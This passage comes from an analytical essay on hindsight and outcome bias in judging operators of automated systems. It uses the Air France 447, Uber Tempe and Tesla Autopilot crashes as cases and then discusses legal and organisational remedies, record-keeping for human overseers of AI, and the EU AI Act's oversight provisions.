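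Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, so the appeal court's conviction was not final. Lawyers warned that further appeals could take years. One of the families' lawyers told Reuters that a second full retrial was possible if the Court of Cassation found fault with the ruling, according to Insurance Journal.

### Was the "major" rating unreasonable before the crash?

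The same test applies to the companies, as it did to the engineers in the Royal Majesty case. Airbus rated a sudden loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, reasoning that crews would be trained in a procedure for it. In December 2008 it told the European regulator about 17 cases of blocked probes on its long-range aircraft since 2003, none of which had led to a crash. Nine of the cases had occurred in 2008, and Airbus could not explain the increase.

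There is a good case that the rating was already unreasonable, because Airbus was relying on a procedure that crews were not using. The BEA assembled the evidence of this after the accident, but pilots' reports and recorded flight data already existed, so the problem could arguably have been found earlier.

There were also explicit warnings. In 2008, after two incidents, the airline Air Caraïbes told the French authorities that it would replace the probes on all its A330s. Two of the nine Air France captains who reported such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009 noted that the failure could be destabilising. At a training symposium in December 2008, Airbus named frozen probes among the problems that could lead to a stall.

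The safe record was also weak evidence. Airbus could have calculated before the crash that, even if each incident had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, all 17 would have ended safely about one time in six.

However, every crew in those cases had kept control of the aircraft. Air France interviewed most of the pilots who reported incidents, and their accounts did not suggest an immediate danger. The probes met standards stricter than the law required. In the autumn of 2008, Airbus thought the available replacement probe was unlikely to perform better in ice crystals, and the probe manufacturer's tests first suggested that it would in February 2009. Air France decided in April to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet, and modified the first aircraft two days before the crash.

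The warnings also stand out more now than they did before the crash. The BEA noted that the authorities received many incident reports of very uneven severity, which made the important ones hard to pick out. A court that begins with a crash caused by frozen probes will look for reports about frozen probes. Hindsight can therefore exaggerate a company's fault as well as an operator's. It may do so more easily for a company, because large companies keep so many documents that a search after an accident will usually find a warning in one of them.

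The companies had a year to work out what the incidents of 2008 meant, while the co-pilots had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. So the strongest criticism is that nobody checked whether crews were using the procedure on which the rating depended. That criticism would have been just as valid if flight 447 had landed in Paris. The claim that Airbus should have chosen a rating that could ground the aircraft relies more on hindsight, because the incidents known at the time had all ended safely.

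On 30 March 2009, before the accident, the European regulator kept the failure's "major" rating after a review with Airbus and declined to make new probes compulsory. The appeal court, knowing about the crash, held that the same rating was negligent.

The regulator's and the court's judgments differed in too many other ways to be treated as the foresight and hindsight conditions of an experiment. The regulator was deciding what to require of airlines and relied partly on Airbus's analysis, while the court was deciding on criminal fault and had years of expert evidence. The case illustrates how knowing the outcome could affect a judgment, but it cannot prove that the investigators, the press or any of the courts were biased.

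## How the drivers in the Uber and Tesla crashes were judged

The pilots of flight 447 were trying to control their aircraft, and investigators and courts have disagreed about how far to excuse their mistakes. The drivers in two car crashes, in Arizona in 2018 and Florida in 2019, were looking away from the road. One way to find out how much the deaths influenced the judgments against these drivers is to ask whether people would have called the same conduct negligent if the cars had hit nobody.

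### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was following a test route, with its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, alone behind the wheel. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

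| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | It had not yet detected Herzberg. | She looked down toward the bottom of the center console. |
| 5.6 | It detected Herzberg about 350 feet away and classified her as a vehicle. | She was looking down. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. | She was looking down. |
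| 1.2 | It recognized an emergency and held back its brakes for one second. | She was looking down. |
| About 1 | It was still holding back the brakes. | She looked up. |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. | She had her eyes on the road. |
| 0.02 | It gave up control. | She turned the steering wheel. |

The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Uber's engineers had not designed the system to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber included the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. If the system calculated after the delay that it could not avoid a crash, it would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

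Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

A law journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect a person in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to do anything useful. But Uber had told its safety drivers to watch the road and step in without waiting for an alert, so it is fairer to ask what she would have seen if she had been watching.

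### What an attentive driver could have done

Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly toward an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle. The officer at the wheel could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB found that Vasquez would have had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds.

Even a careful driver might not have noticed Herzberg at once, because the car was coming out of a bend, where drivers seldom look beyond their own lane. The investigators therefore also considered the moment when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before the impact. They calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. A driver probably had closer to 2.7 seconds. The investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time remaining, but a car braking to a stop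 covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green, who has worked as an expert witness, argues that Vasquez's looking away "had no effect on the outcome". He says that Herzberg was hard to see, that nobody expects a pedestrian to walk into the path of a car so far from a junction, and that supervising reliable automation slows people's reactions. He concludes that very few people supervising such a car would have avoided hitting her.

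That conclusion is too strong. If all these difficulties had delayed an attentive driver's braking until three seconds after the car reached the straight, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 25 mph instead of 39, based on the NTSB's figures for speed and braking. Attention would have made no difference only if the driver had looked at her for nearly four seconds without reacting.

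Green's doubts matter much more to a homicide charge, which requires proof that the driver's negligence caused the death, than to whether she was negligent.

### The same conduct when the car hit nobody

The camera inside the car recorded the whole trip, including how Vasquez behaved when nothing went wrong. About 23 minutes before the crash, on her first loop of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds while driving along the same stretch of road, but nobody was crossing. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car travels about a third of a mile in that time.

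That harmless glance was worse, by the before-the-event standard, than the five-second one that preceded the death. Both glances were part of a pattern. The NTSB found that she looked down toward the console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and that she did so 23 times in the last three minutes.

Uber's treatment of other safety drivers gives some idea of how people judged such conduct before anyone died. The company banned phone use in its test cars and classed it as a critical infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the rule, fired nine of them and retrained the rest. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes two of the fired drivers, neither of whom had hit anyone. Adam Caplinger took a photo at a red light and kept typing after the car moved off. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the company's poster warning drivers not to touch their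 phones, photographed a plane's vapor trail.

What Vasquez was looking at remains in dispute. Hulu records show that her personal phone was streaming the talent show *The Voice* throughout the trip. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's route, but its log showed that she had not touched it in the period before the crash. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

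If the lawyers were right, she had a better reason for looking down, and Uber may have shared responsibility for the distraction. Either way, she looked away from the road far more often than glancing at a message requires.

Learned Hand's formula also supports a finding of negligence without relying on the death. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Suppose an attentive safety driver would prevent one death in 500,000 loops, about a tenth of the rate the crash might suggest, and a life is worth $10 million. Paying attention is then worth $20 a loop. Nobody can concentrate perfectly for a whole shift, but leaving a phone in a bag for a loop of about 20 minutes is almost no burden on the driver.

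The case is therefore weak evidence of hindsight bias. A harsh judgment suggests bias only if we have reason to think people would have been more lenient without knowing the outcome. If 95% of people would already have called the conduct careless, an average hindsight effect of 0.39 standard deviations would raise the figure only to about 98%. The death could still have greatly affected how severely people thought she should be punished.

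### From a company rule to a felony charge

Drivers who broke the phone rule without hitting anyone faced retraining or dismissal, while Vasquez faced up to eight years in prison. Much of that difference comes from the law, since negligent homicide requires a death. Whether the law should punish the same carelessness more severely when someone dies is a question of moral luck, and a court that applies such a law is not necessarily making an error of judgment.

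Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county's attorney to decide on charges. That attorney, Polk (2019), replied without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and returned the case to Maricopa County. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

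newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023) describes the offense as recklessly exposing another person to "a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury". That fits her conduct better than homicide does, because it depends on the risk she created, not on whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time. But it is hard to imagine a prosecutor bringing a felony charge over the 26-second glance if the car had returned safely to the garage. A plea bargain also reflects what each side feared from a trial, so it is poor evidence of what a jury would have decided.

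Uber's decisions should be judged the same way. Until the autumn of 2017 the company put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record how the system performed. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Supervisors could have used the camera footage to check whether people working alone stayed attentive, but they rarely looked at it.

Wired reports that the staff who trained the safety drivers were uneasy about this arrangement before the crash. Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, wrote to executives and company lawyers that test cars were being damaged nearly every other day. He urged them to put a second person back in each car. Pedestrians were also a known danger. Uber's training course included dummies that crossed the road outside crosswalks, and safety drivers told investigators they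 routinely met people doing the same.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that disasters typically follow this pattern, in which organizations knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act on them. Hindsight makes such warnings easier to find, as it did with the probe failures before flight 447. But Uber relied on one person's attention and hardly ever checked it, which was a poor decision whether or not Miller had written his email. The case for calling Uber careless therefore depends on the outcome about as little as the case against Vasquez does, although only she faced charges.

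### Did hindsight lead the board to put the driver first?

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and to monitor the driving system, because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

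Green finds this order astonishing, because the investigators explain in the same report that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation. Vasquez had completed the route 72 times without a crash. Green argues that the investigators imagined her looking at the road, saw that this would have prevented the crash, and so treated her looking away as the explanation. He thinks they should have asked why looking away had come to seem safe to her, and he finds the answer in the conditions Uber had created. He also accuses them of circular reasoning, because they infer her complacency from the collision and then use it to explain the collision.

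The charge of circularity is wrong because the evidence that the driver was not watching came from a camera and would exist without the collision. Green's account of why the driver felt safe is more persuasive. It explains how a person could drift into looking away for 26 seconds and is a good reason to blame Uber more, but it does not show that she was unable to put the phone away.

His best argument is about the order of the causes and doesn't depend on hindsight bias as psychologists define it. He suspects that the board attributes a crash to whoever had the last chance to prevent it. He points out that it did not apply this rule consistently, because Herzberg's decision to cross and the system's failure to brake also came just before the impact. He cites a 2009 review by Holden of 27 crashes investigated by the NTSB, in which the agency attributed 26 to a person. That figure alone cannot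 prove a bias, because we would also need to know in how many of the 27 a person really was the best explanation.

The argument for the finding is that every other part of the test depended on Vasquez's attention as a safeguard. Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes and employed her to catch them. Although the NTSB does not assign blame, many readers will assume that a "probable cause" deserves more blame than a "contributing" one, and the evidence does not require that ranking. The board could have named the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to guard against it as joint causes without changing any of its factual findings.

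In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence of events "was predictable except for the exact time and place". Hindsight may have encouraged this certainty. It was predictable that some safety driver would eventually stop watching, but it was much harder to foresee that this would happen as a pedestrian crossed in the dark and the system failed to recognize her, even if each of these was a known possibility.

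### How the video shaped opinion

Within days, Tempe police published footage of the final seconds, although the county attorney had warned that releasing it could jeopardize the suspect's right to fair proceedings. One camera faced the road and the other faced Vasquez, and the two views tend to lead viewers to opposite mistakes.

Investigators who visited the road at the same hour as the crash found it considerably brighter than it looks in the video. Polk also concluded that the video "likely does not accurately depict the events", and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen. The crash looks almost unavoidable in the video's view of the road because Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before the impact. A driver who first saw her then would have had to start braking in less than a second to stop in time.

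Shortly after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that it would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg came out of the shadows. After testing the visibility and obtaining the Hulu records, the police called the crash "entirely avoidable". Their judgment probably became harsher because of this new evidence. Knowledge of the outcome cannot explain the change, because they knew about the death both times.

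The view of Vasquez has the opposite effect. She looks down, then looks up and gasps, and anyone watching already knows what she is about to see. Green argues that such a clip seems to need no explanation because it leaves out the 72 uneventful loops and everything Uber had failed to do. But it also leaves out most of her earlier glances at the console. Someone who watched the whole recording would better understand why she felt safe, but would also learn how little she had been watching the road.

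Footage like this may strengthen hindsight bias, since computer animation did so in the experimental study of road accidents by Roese and colleagues. Unlike real footage, an animation requires somebody to choose its viewpoint, lighting and timing, and each choice can make a hazard look more obvious than it was. Real footage can also mislead, and the Tempe recording made the hazard look less obvious than it was.

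Someone who has replayed a six-second clip several times may also mistakenly feel that the danger was plain at the start, given the memory error that Fessel, Epstude and Roese found. The NTSB reduced this risk by working from measured distances and considering where a driver would normally be looking at each point.

The Tempe recording could be used for a better experiment. Researchers could show one group the 26-second glance from the first loop and another group the five-second glance from the second, stopping both clips before the outcome. They would then tell half of each group what happened next. People who judge only the conduct should rate the longer glance as more careless. If those who are told what happened instead rate the shorter glance, which preceded the death, as more careless, the experiment will have measured outcome bias using footage of a real operator.

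### Benavides v. Tesla

Vasquez was paid to supervise an experimental car, while George McGee was driving his own Tesla Model S. Its Autopilot system can steer and control the speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

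A car at that speed covers about 90 feet a second. Bending down to search for a phone while approaching an intersection would have been careless even if the intersection had been empty, so the finding against McGee hardly depends on the outcome. It was harder to decide whether Tesla should share the responsibility.

In Benavides, Tesla argued that a distracted driver was to blame, as it had in earlier cases. The first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that Benavides was different because the victim was a third party. Before the trial, the court largely rejected Tesla's argument, holding that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defectively designed.

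In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It concluded that the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Tesla was to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to her boyfriend and $200 million in punitive damages, or about $243 million in all. The first two sums together equal 33% of about $129 million in compensation. McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla had reportedly declined to settle for $60 million.

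Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the award violated Florida law and the company's constitutional right to due process, and that references at trial to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla also cited a pre-trial agreement that it said capped punitive damages at three times compensation. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that cap would reduce the total to about $170 million.

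In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's challenge to the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla indicated that it would appeal.

Knowing about the death could have influenced the jury's view of Tesla more easily than its view of McGee. Whether a warning system is good enough is a matter of degree, and jurors who know that it failed once may overestimate how likely it was to fail. The citizens' decisions in Hastie and Viscusi's railroad experiment suggest that punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of the award, may be especially vulnerable to this bias.

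But some evidence against Tesla also predated the crash. A driver using Autopilot had died in Florida in May 2016. The NTSB found that the probable cause included inattention and overreliance on automation, and in 2017 it recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. So two years before McGee dropped his phone, Tesla had reason to expect that some drivers would be inattentive. Musk's statements can also be relevant if he made them before the crash and they affected what drivers expected of Autopilot. What Tesla should have done still depends on how well a better system would have worked and what it would have cost.

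The jury's percentages are also hard to interpret as measures of blame. They have to add up to 100, so any evidence that raises Tesla's share lowers McGee's, even though his conduct was no less careless. If drivers predictably stop watching, that gives a designer more reason to guard against it without giving a better excuse to a driver who goes looking for a phone at 62 mph. In Tempe, Uber settled with Herzberg's family and never stood trial, so no jury had to decide the company's share of responsibility for her death.

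## What can keep knowledge of the outcome from deciding the verdict

The jurors in *Benavides* knew about the death before they considered what McGee or Tesla should have done, as jurors in such cases almost always do. Courts and employers can try to correct for that knowledge with better information or instructions, or they can have people judge the conduct before learning how it ended.

### Giving people the odds

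In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń compared three corrections in ten experiments with 2,043 American adults. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that a flood is unlikely this year and spends the money for flood barriers on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

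Participants rated how likely a flood had been and whether the farmer had good reasons to expect none. They also rated whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (a test of negligence), how blameworthy she was, and how much punishment she deserved. Some participants had no help, while others had one of three remedies:

- They estimated the chance of a flood before learning the ending, and again afterwards.
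- They read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened.
- They read that an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

The table gives the effect of the outcome, meaning the difference (d) between ratings after the bad ending and ratings after the good one.

| Judgment | No remedy | Estimate first | Both endings | Expert's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 0.66 | 0.57 | no reliable effect | 0.10 |
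| Reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 | 0.49 | no reliable effect | 0.25 |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.46 | no reliable effect | 0.28 |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Estimating first helped least of the three remedies. Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the experiments with a story about a driver who speeds through an intersection, and combined the results. Estimating first did not reliably change the outcome's effect on judgments of negligence or blame, but the other two remedies reduced the outcome's effect on all five judgments.

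Kneer and Skoczeń's conclusion that the expert's figure cancels out hindsight bias is a little too strong. With about 85 people reading each ending, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43, so the remaining effect of 0.28 for negligence may be real. More than half of the participants also rated the flood as more likely than the 5% they had just read.

The experiments help explain how an outcome leads to blame. Without a remedy, people who read about the deaths thought the farmer had weaker reasons to expect a dry year, so they were more inclined to say she should have been aware of the risk, and they blamed her more. The first two judgments accounted statistically for most of the outcome's effect on blame. As with the German judges, these statistics alone can't show which judgment people made first. But the expert's figure directly changed the perceived probability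 and also reduced the effect on negligence, which is better evidence that the perceived probability influences the verdict.

Punishment depended much more on the deaths themselves. About two-thirds of the effect on punishment did not come from people's judgments of probability or negligence, and a substantial effect remained when people had the expert's estimate of the probability. Correcting people's estimates of the odds therefore works better against hindsight bias than against outcome bias.

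Another 84 people read both versions of the flood story side by side. About 80% rated the two farmers equally negligent, but only 49% thought they deserved equal punishment. So most people seem to accept judging negligence by what was known before the event once they can see that only luck differed. An investigator could make the same comparison with real records by placing the alert that preceded a death next to a similar alert that the operator dismissed without any harm following.

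An expert's estimate would be harder to use in a real trial than in the story, where nobody disputes it. In American and British courts, each side presents its own experts, who know about the accident when they make their estimates. If one says 2% and the other 20%, the jurors must decide whom to believe, and the death may influence their choice. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that such testimony is powerful and that courts should choose carefully who gives it.

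A figure calculated from records that predate the accident, such as the 98 false alarms in every 100 pressure alerts, is safer from hindsight. The radiology experiments support using such figures, since jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI's flags were false. The court must still ask whether the operator knew the figure or could have known it.

### Warnings and alternative endings

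Warning people about hindsight has often failed, as the instruction in the Duluth experiment did. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, suggests that warnings usually come too late, after jurors have absorbed the outcome. He gave 132 people a short case about either a prank that led to an old man's heart attack or a speech that preceded two killings. Half of them first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened. Those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% among the rest.

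The difference is unlikely to be chance, but everyone in the experiment knew about the injury when they judged the conduct, so we can't tell whether 41.9% is closer to the right answer or too low. The warning also told people which way they tend to err, so some may simply have lowered their answers. Timing can't fully explain the earlier failures, because the judge in the Duluth experiment gave a warning at the start as well as at the end.

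More specific instructions may work better. Conklin describes a study by Clarkson and colleagues in which mock jurors judged an auditor. A plain description of hindsight bias had no effect, but a longer version that called using later information against the auditor "inappropriate and unfair" reduced the bias. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, the bias also practically disappeared when Clarkson and colleagues told people that an auditor found negligent might face a severe fine or expulsion from the profession. Real jurors already know that their verdict has consequences, so a reminder may add less in court.

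Having people consider other ways events could have gone has worked better, provided they write down the alternatives or estimate how likely each one was. Lowe and Reckers asked mock jurors about an auditor who had judged a company stable six months before it failed. The jurors were more lenient after assessing two ways the company might have survived and adding one of their own.

Asking for too many alternatives can backfire, because people who struggle to think of them may conclude that the outcome was inevitable. The method may also fail with professionals. Conklin cites an experiment in which it made no difference to practicing state judges.

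A judge can hardly make jurors do written exercises, but a lawyer can describe the alternatives for them. In a 1998 experiment by Stallard and Worthington, 29% of people who did not know the outcome thought a board's decision was negligent, compared with 57% of those who did. The figure was 37% among people who knew the outcome but also heard the defense lawyer warn against second-guessing the board, so the warning removed 20 of the 28 percentage points that hindsight had added. Lawyers can't count on this, because the defense lawyer's argument in the Duluth experiment removed almost none of the hindsight effect.

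In the control-room operator's case, a lawyer could describe an ending in which the alert is false, like 49 others that the operator was right to dismiss, and a twenty-minute check leaves the rest of the plant unwatched. Judges who sit without a jury don't face the same practical difficulty with written exercises, and Wittlin suggests that they write out one or two alternative endings themselves.

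### Judging the conduct before learning the outcome

People can't be influenced by an outcome they don't know or guess. In a 1996 experiment that *Hindsight Evidence* describes, Susan and Gary LaBine asked people about a therapist who was treating a dangerous patient. Of those told that the patient became violent, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 9% of those not told what happened next and 6% of those told there was no violence. Smith and Greene (2005) also found that jurors judged a defendant less negligent when they heard about the conduct but not the injuries.

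Courts can split a trial so that jurors first decide whether the defendant was at fault, and hear about the harm only if they find fault. Zeisel and Callahan (1963) studied a federal court district in Illinois that permitted split trials. Defendants won about a third of the ordinary trials but more than half of the split ones. Splitting was optional, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. A higher win rate also doesn't prove that the verdicts were more accurate.

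A simulated trial by Horowitz and Bordens gave a similar result. Jurors decided for the claimants 85.4% of the time in a single trial and 68.6% of the time in a split one. But they were judging whether something was capable of causing the harm, not whether anyone had been careless.

Splitting a trial does not fully hide the outcome from jurors. They can assume that somebody was hurt, and as Conklin points out, they may see the claimant testify in a wheelchair. In a case about an operator, the accusation itself can also reveal the outcome. For example, a claim that a safety driver failed to brake for a pedestrian suggests that the car hit one. The court can still hide how badly the pedestrian was hurt, which may help to limit outcome bias. Splitting a trial can also add to its cost, because witnesses may have to appear twice.

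An employer has more freedom. The chemical plant could give reviewers from another site ten alerts that the operator dismissed, including the fatal one, without saying which it was or that anyone had died. The reviewers would rate how careful the operator was each time. If they rated the fatal dismissal no worse than the other nine, the plant would have no reason to treat it as unusually careless. If they rated it worse because the pressure was rising faster than usual, the criticism would be fair, since the operator could see the same reading. They might also find all ten dismissals careless, which would mean the plant's problem began before the night of the accident.

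The objection to all these methods is that they discard real evidence. Wittlin favors such evidence in *Hindsight Evidence*, and would normally admit the outcome if it should change the minds of most rational jurors. But even she would have a judge exclude it when the case is close, the outcome is weak evidence, and bias is likely to change jurors' votes.

She also thinks that considering alternatives helps people give an outcome its proper weight. To learn about an operator from an accident, people must ask how often careful operators have the same accident. Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff found that people tend not to look for that kind of information but use it when somebody provides it.

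Reviewers can learn the outcome later instead of never. They would judge the conduct from the records and write down their conclusion before learning the outcome. Afterward, they could change that conclusion only by naming a fact about the operator's conduct or knowledge that the outcome makes more likely. For example, a death could make it more likely that the operator never looked at the pressure reading, unless a log showed that the operator did.

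The requirement to name a fact is important because committing to an estimate before learning the outcome gave Kneer and Skoczeń's participants little protection against bias. A written first judgment does at least let others see how far the reviewers changed their judgment and whether their reason was good.

### Inquiries that do not assign blame

Safety investigators need to know the outcome, so aviation law instead limits the purpose of their work. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation. The purpose is not "to apportion blame or liability", in the wording given by SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that publishes the annex, adds in its *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) that any proceedings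 to assign blame must be separate from the safety investigation.

Investigators can make this separation and still write that a crew should have acted differently, as the reports on the Royal Majesty and the Charlotte crash show.

American law goes further by keeping the safety board's conclusions out of some courtrooms. Under the U.S. Code, no part of a board report about an accident may be used as evidence in "a civil action for damages" that results from it. The regulation in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* applies this rule to the report containing the probable cause. If a jury had heard a civil claim over Elaine Herzberg's death, it could not have relied on the NTSB's finding, which named the safety driver first.

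Courts have also applied the rule to expert witnesses. In a case between Olympic Air and a helicopter company, described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, the judge struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

The rule has two large gaps. First, by its wording it covers civil claims for damages, so it does not protect an operator from prosecution or dismissal. Second, lawyers can still use the facts of the investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the board's conclusions from a "factual accident report", which contains the results of the investigator's work. An expert who reads the factual report knows how the accident ended and may reach the same conclusion as the board for the same biased reasons. The rule therefore keeps jurors from deferring to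 an official finding, but it does not reduce their own hindsight bias.

### Asking what comparable operators would have done

Employers who follow a "just culture" policy are supposed to judge an operator's conduct without regard to the outcome. That is also only an instruction, and knowing about it may not be enough to prevent bias. In the experiment by Lea and colleagues, patient-safety experts recommended punishment more often after a death than after a harmless incident, although the staff had done the same thing in both cases.

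Many of these policies include a substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularized in the 1990s. A manager imagines a colleague with similar training and experience in the operator's place, and asks whether the colleague would have acted in the same way. If so, punishing the operator will achieve little, because the next person would probably do the same.

Knowing the outcome can easily influence the answers in a substitution test. Suppose the manager asks other control-room workers whether they would have dismissed the alert that came before the explosion. They now know that the alert was real, and most people would like to think they would have checked. In Ana Martins's experiment, pilots answered almost exactly the question used in a substitution test, and they said they would be less likely to make a decision themselves when they had read that it ended badly.

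The manager can also let the outcome influence the verdict by describing the situation unfairly. "Pressure was rising in a damaged pipe" includes a fact the operator didn't know. Even "pressure was rising in a pipe" is misleading if it leaves out the false alerts earlier in the shift.

A small panel makes this problem worse. Suppose 80% of competent operators would dismiss the alert, and the manager asks three of them. Even if all three know exactly what they would do, the chance that they all say they would dismiss it is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If knowing about the explosion shifts their answers by the average hindsight effect of 0.39 standard deviations, the share of operators who say they would dismiss it falls from 80% to about 67%, and the chance that all three say so falls to about 31%.

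It is better to count what colleagues did than to ask what they would have done, because knowing the outcome can change their answers. If other operators received 200 similar alerts in the year before the accident and dismissed 190 of them without a check, the manager can see how they acted before anyone knew the outcome. The BEA made this kind of comparison when it looked at 13 other crews who had lost their speed readings.

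A common practice can still be careless. If a check takes ten seconds and nearly everyone skips it, a court may find that they were all negligent. The substitution test is more useful for deciding whether to single out one operator for punishment than for deciding whether the operator took reasonable care.

### What to record when people oversee AI

Most of these remedies depend on records that somebody must start keeping before an accident. For a person who supervises an AI system, the most important ones are these:

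| Record | What it lets a reviewer find out |
|---|---|
| The screen as the operator saw it, with the time each item appeared and the version of the software | Whether the operator could have noticed the problem, and when |
| Every alert of the same kind, how operators responded, and whether the alert was real | How likely a real fault was, and what colleagues usually did |
| The number of alerts or requests per hour, the operator's other tasks, and the time since the last break | How much attention each decision could have received |
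| The dated standard for when to check, override the system or call for help | Whether the operator broke a rule that existed before the accident |

Investigators need a record of what was on the screen, even if they have a log of what the AI calculated. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver marked its positions as invalid, but showed this to the officers only in small letters on a display in another room. A log of the data alone would make the failure look far more obvious than it was.

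The plant can calculate a false-alarm rate only if somebody later checks whether the dismissed alerts, or at least a sample of them, were false. Reviewers should use the rate that was available on the day of the accident and find out whether anyone had told the operator what it was.

Workload records can show that a standard was impossible to meet. Suppose an employee has to approve 400 actions by AI agents in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, even with no breaks or other work. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking everything would take more than 13 hours. The employer must reduce the number of requests or decide in advance which ones need a full check, such as any that would delete data. If an agent later deletes a customer's records, a reviewer can ask whether the employee followed that rule.

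A standard set in advance is useful only if it is realistic. After an accident, a company could point to a rule that operators must "carefully review every action", even though its managers had never given them enough time to do so. Logs from ordinary shifts would show whether operators followed the rule and whether managers enforced it.

Better records can also strengthen hindsight bias, and Roese and Vohs warn that new ways of visualizing data may do the same. Reviewers should therefore watch a replay of the whole screen at its original speed, starting well before the alert, and also watch some shifts when nothing went wrong.

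### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight and logs for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that provides a system and the organization that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

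Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider must make operators aware of the bias, but the organization that uses the system controls many of its causes, including working conditions. They also note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act therefore tries to keep operators from relying too much on the machine, but has no comparable provision for hindsight bias in the people who later judge them.

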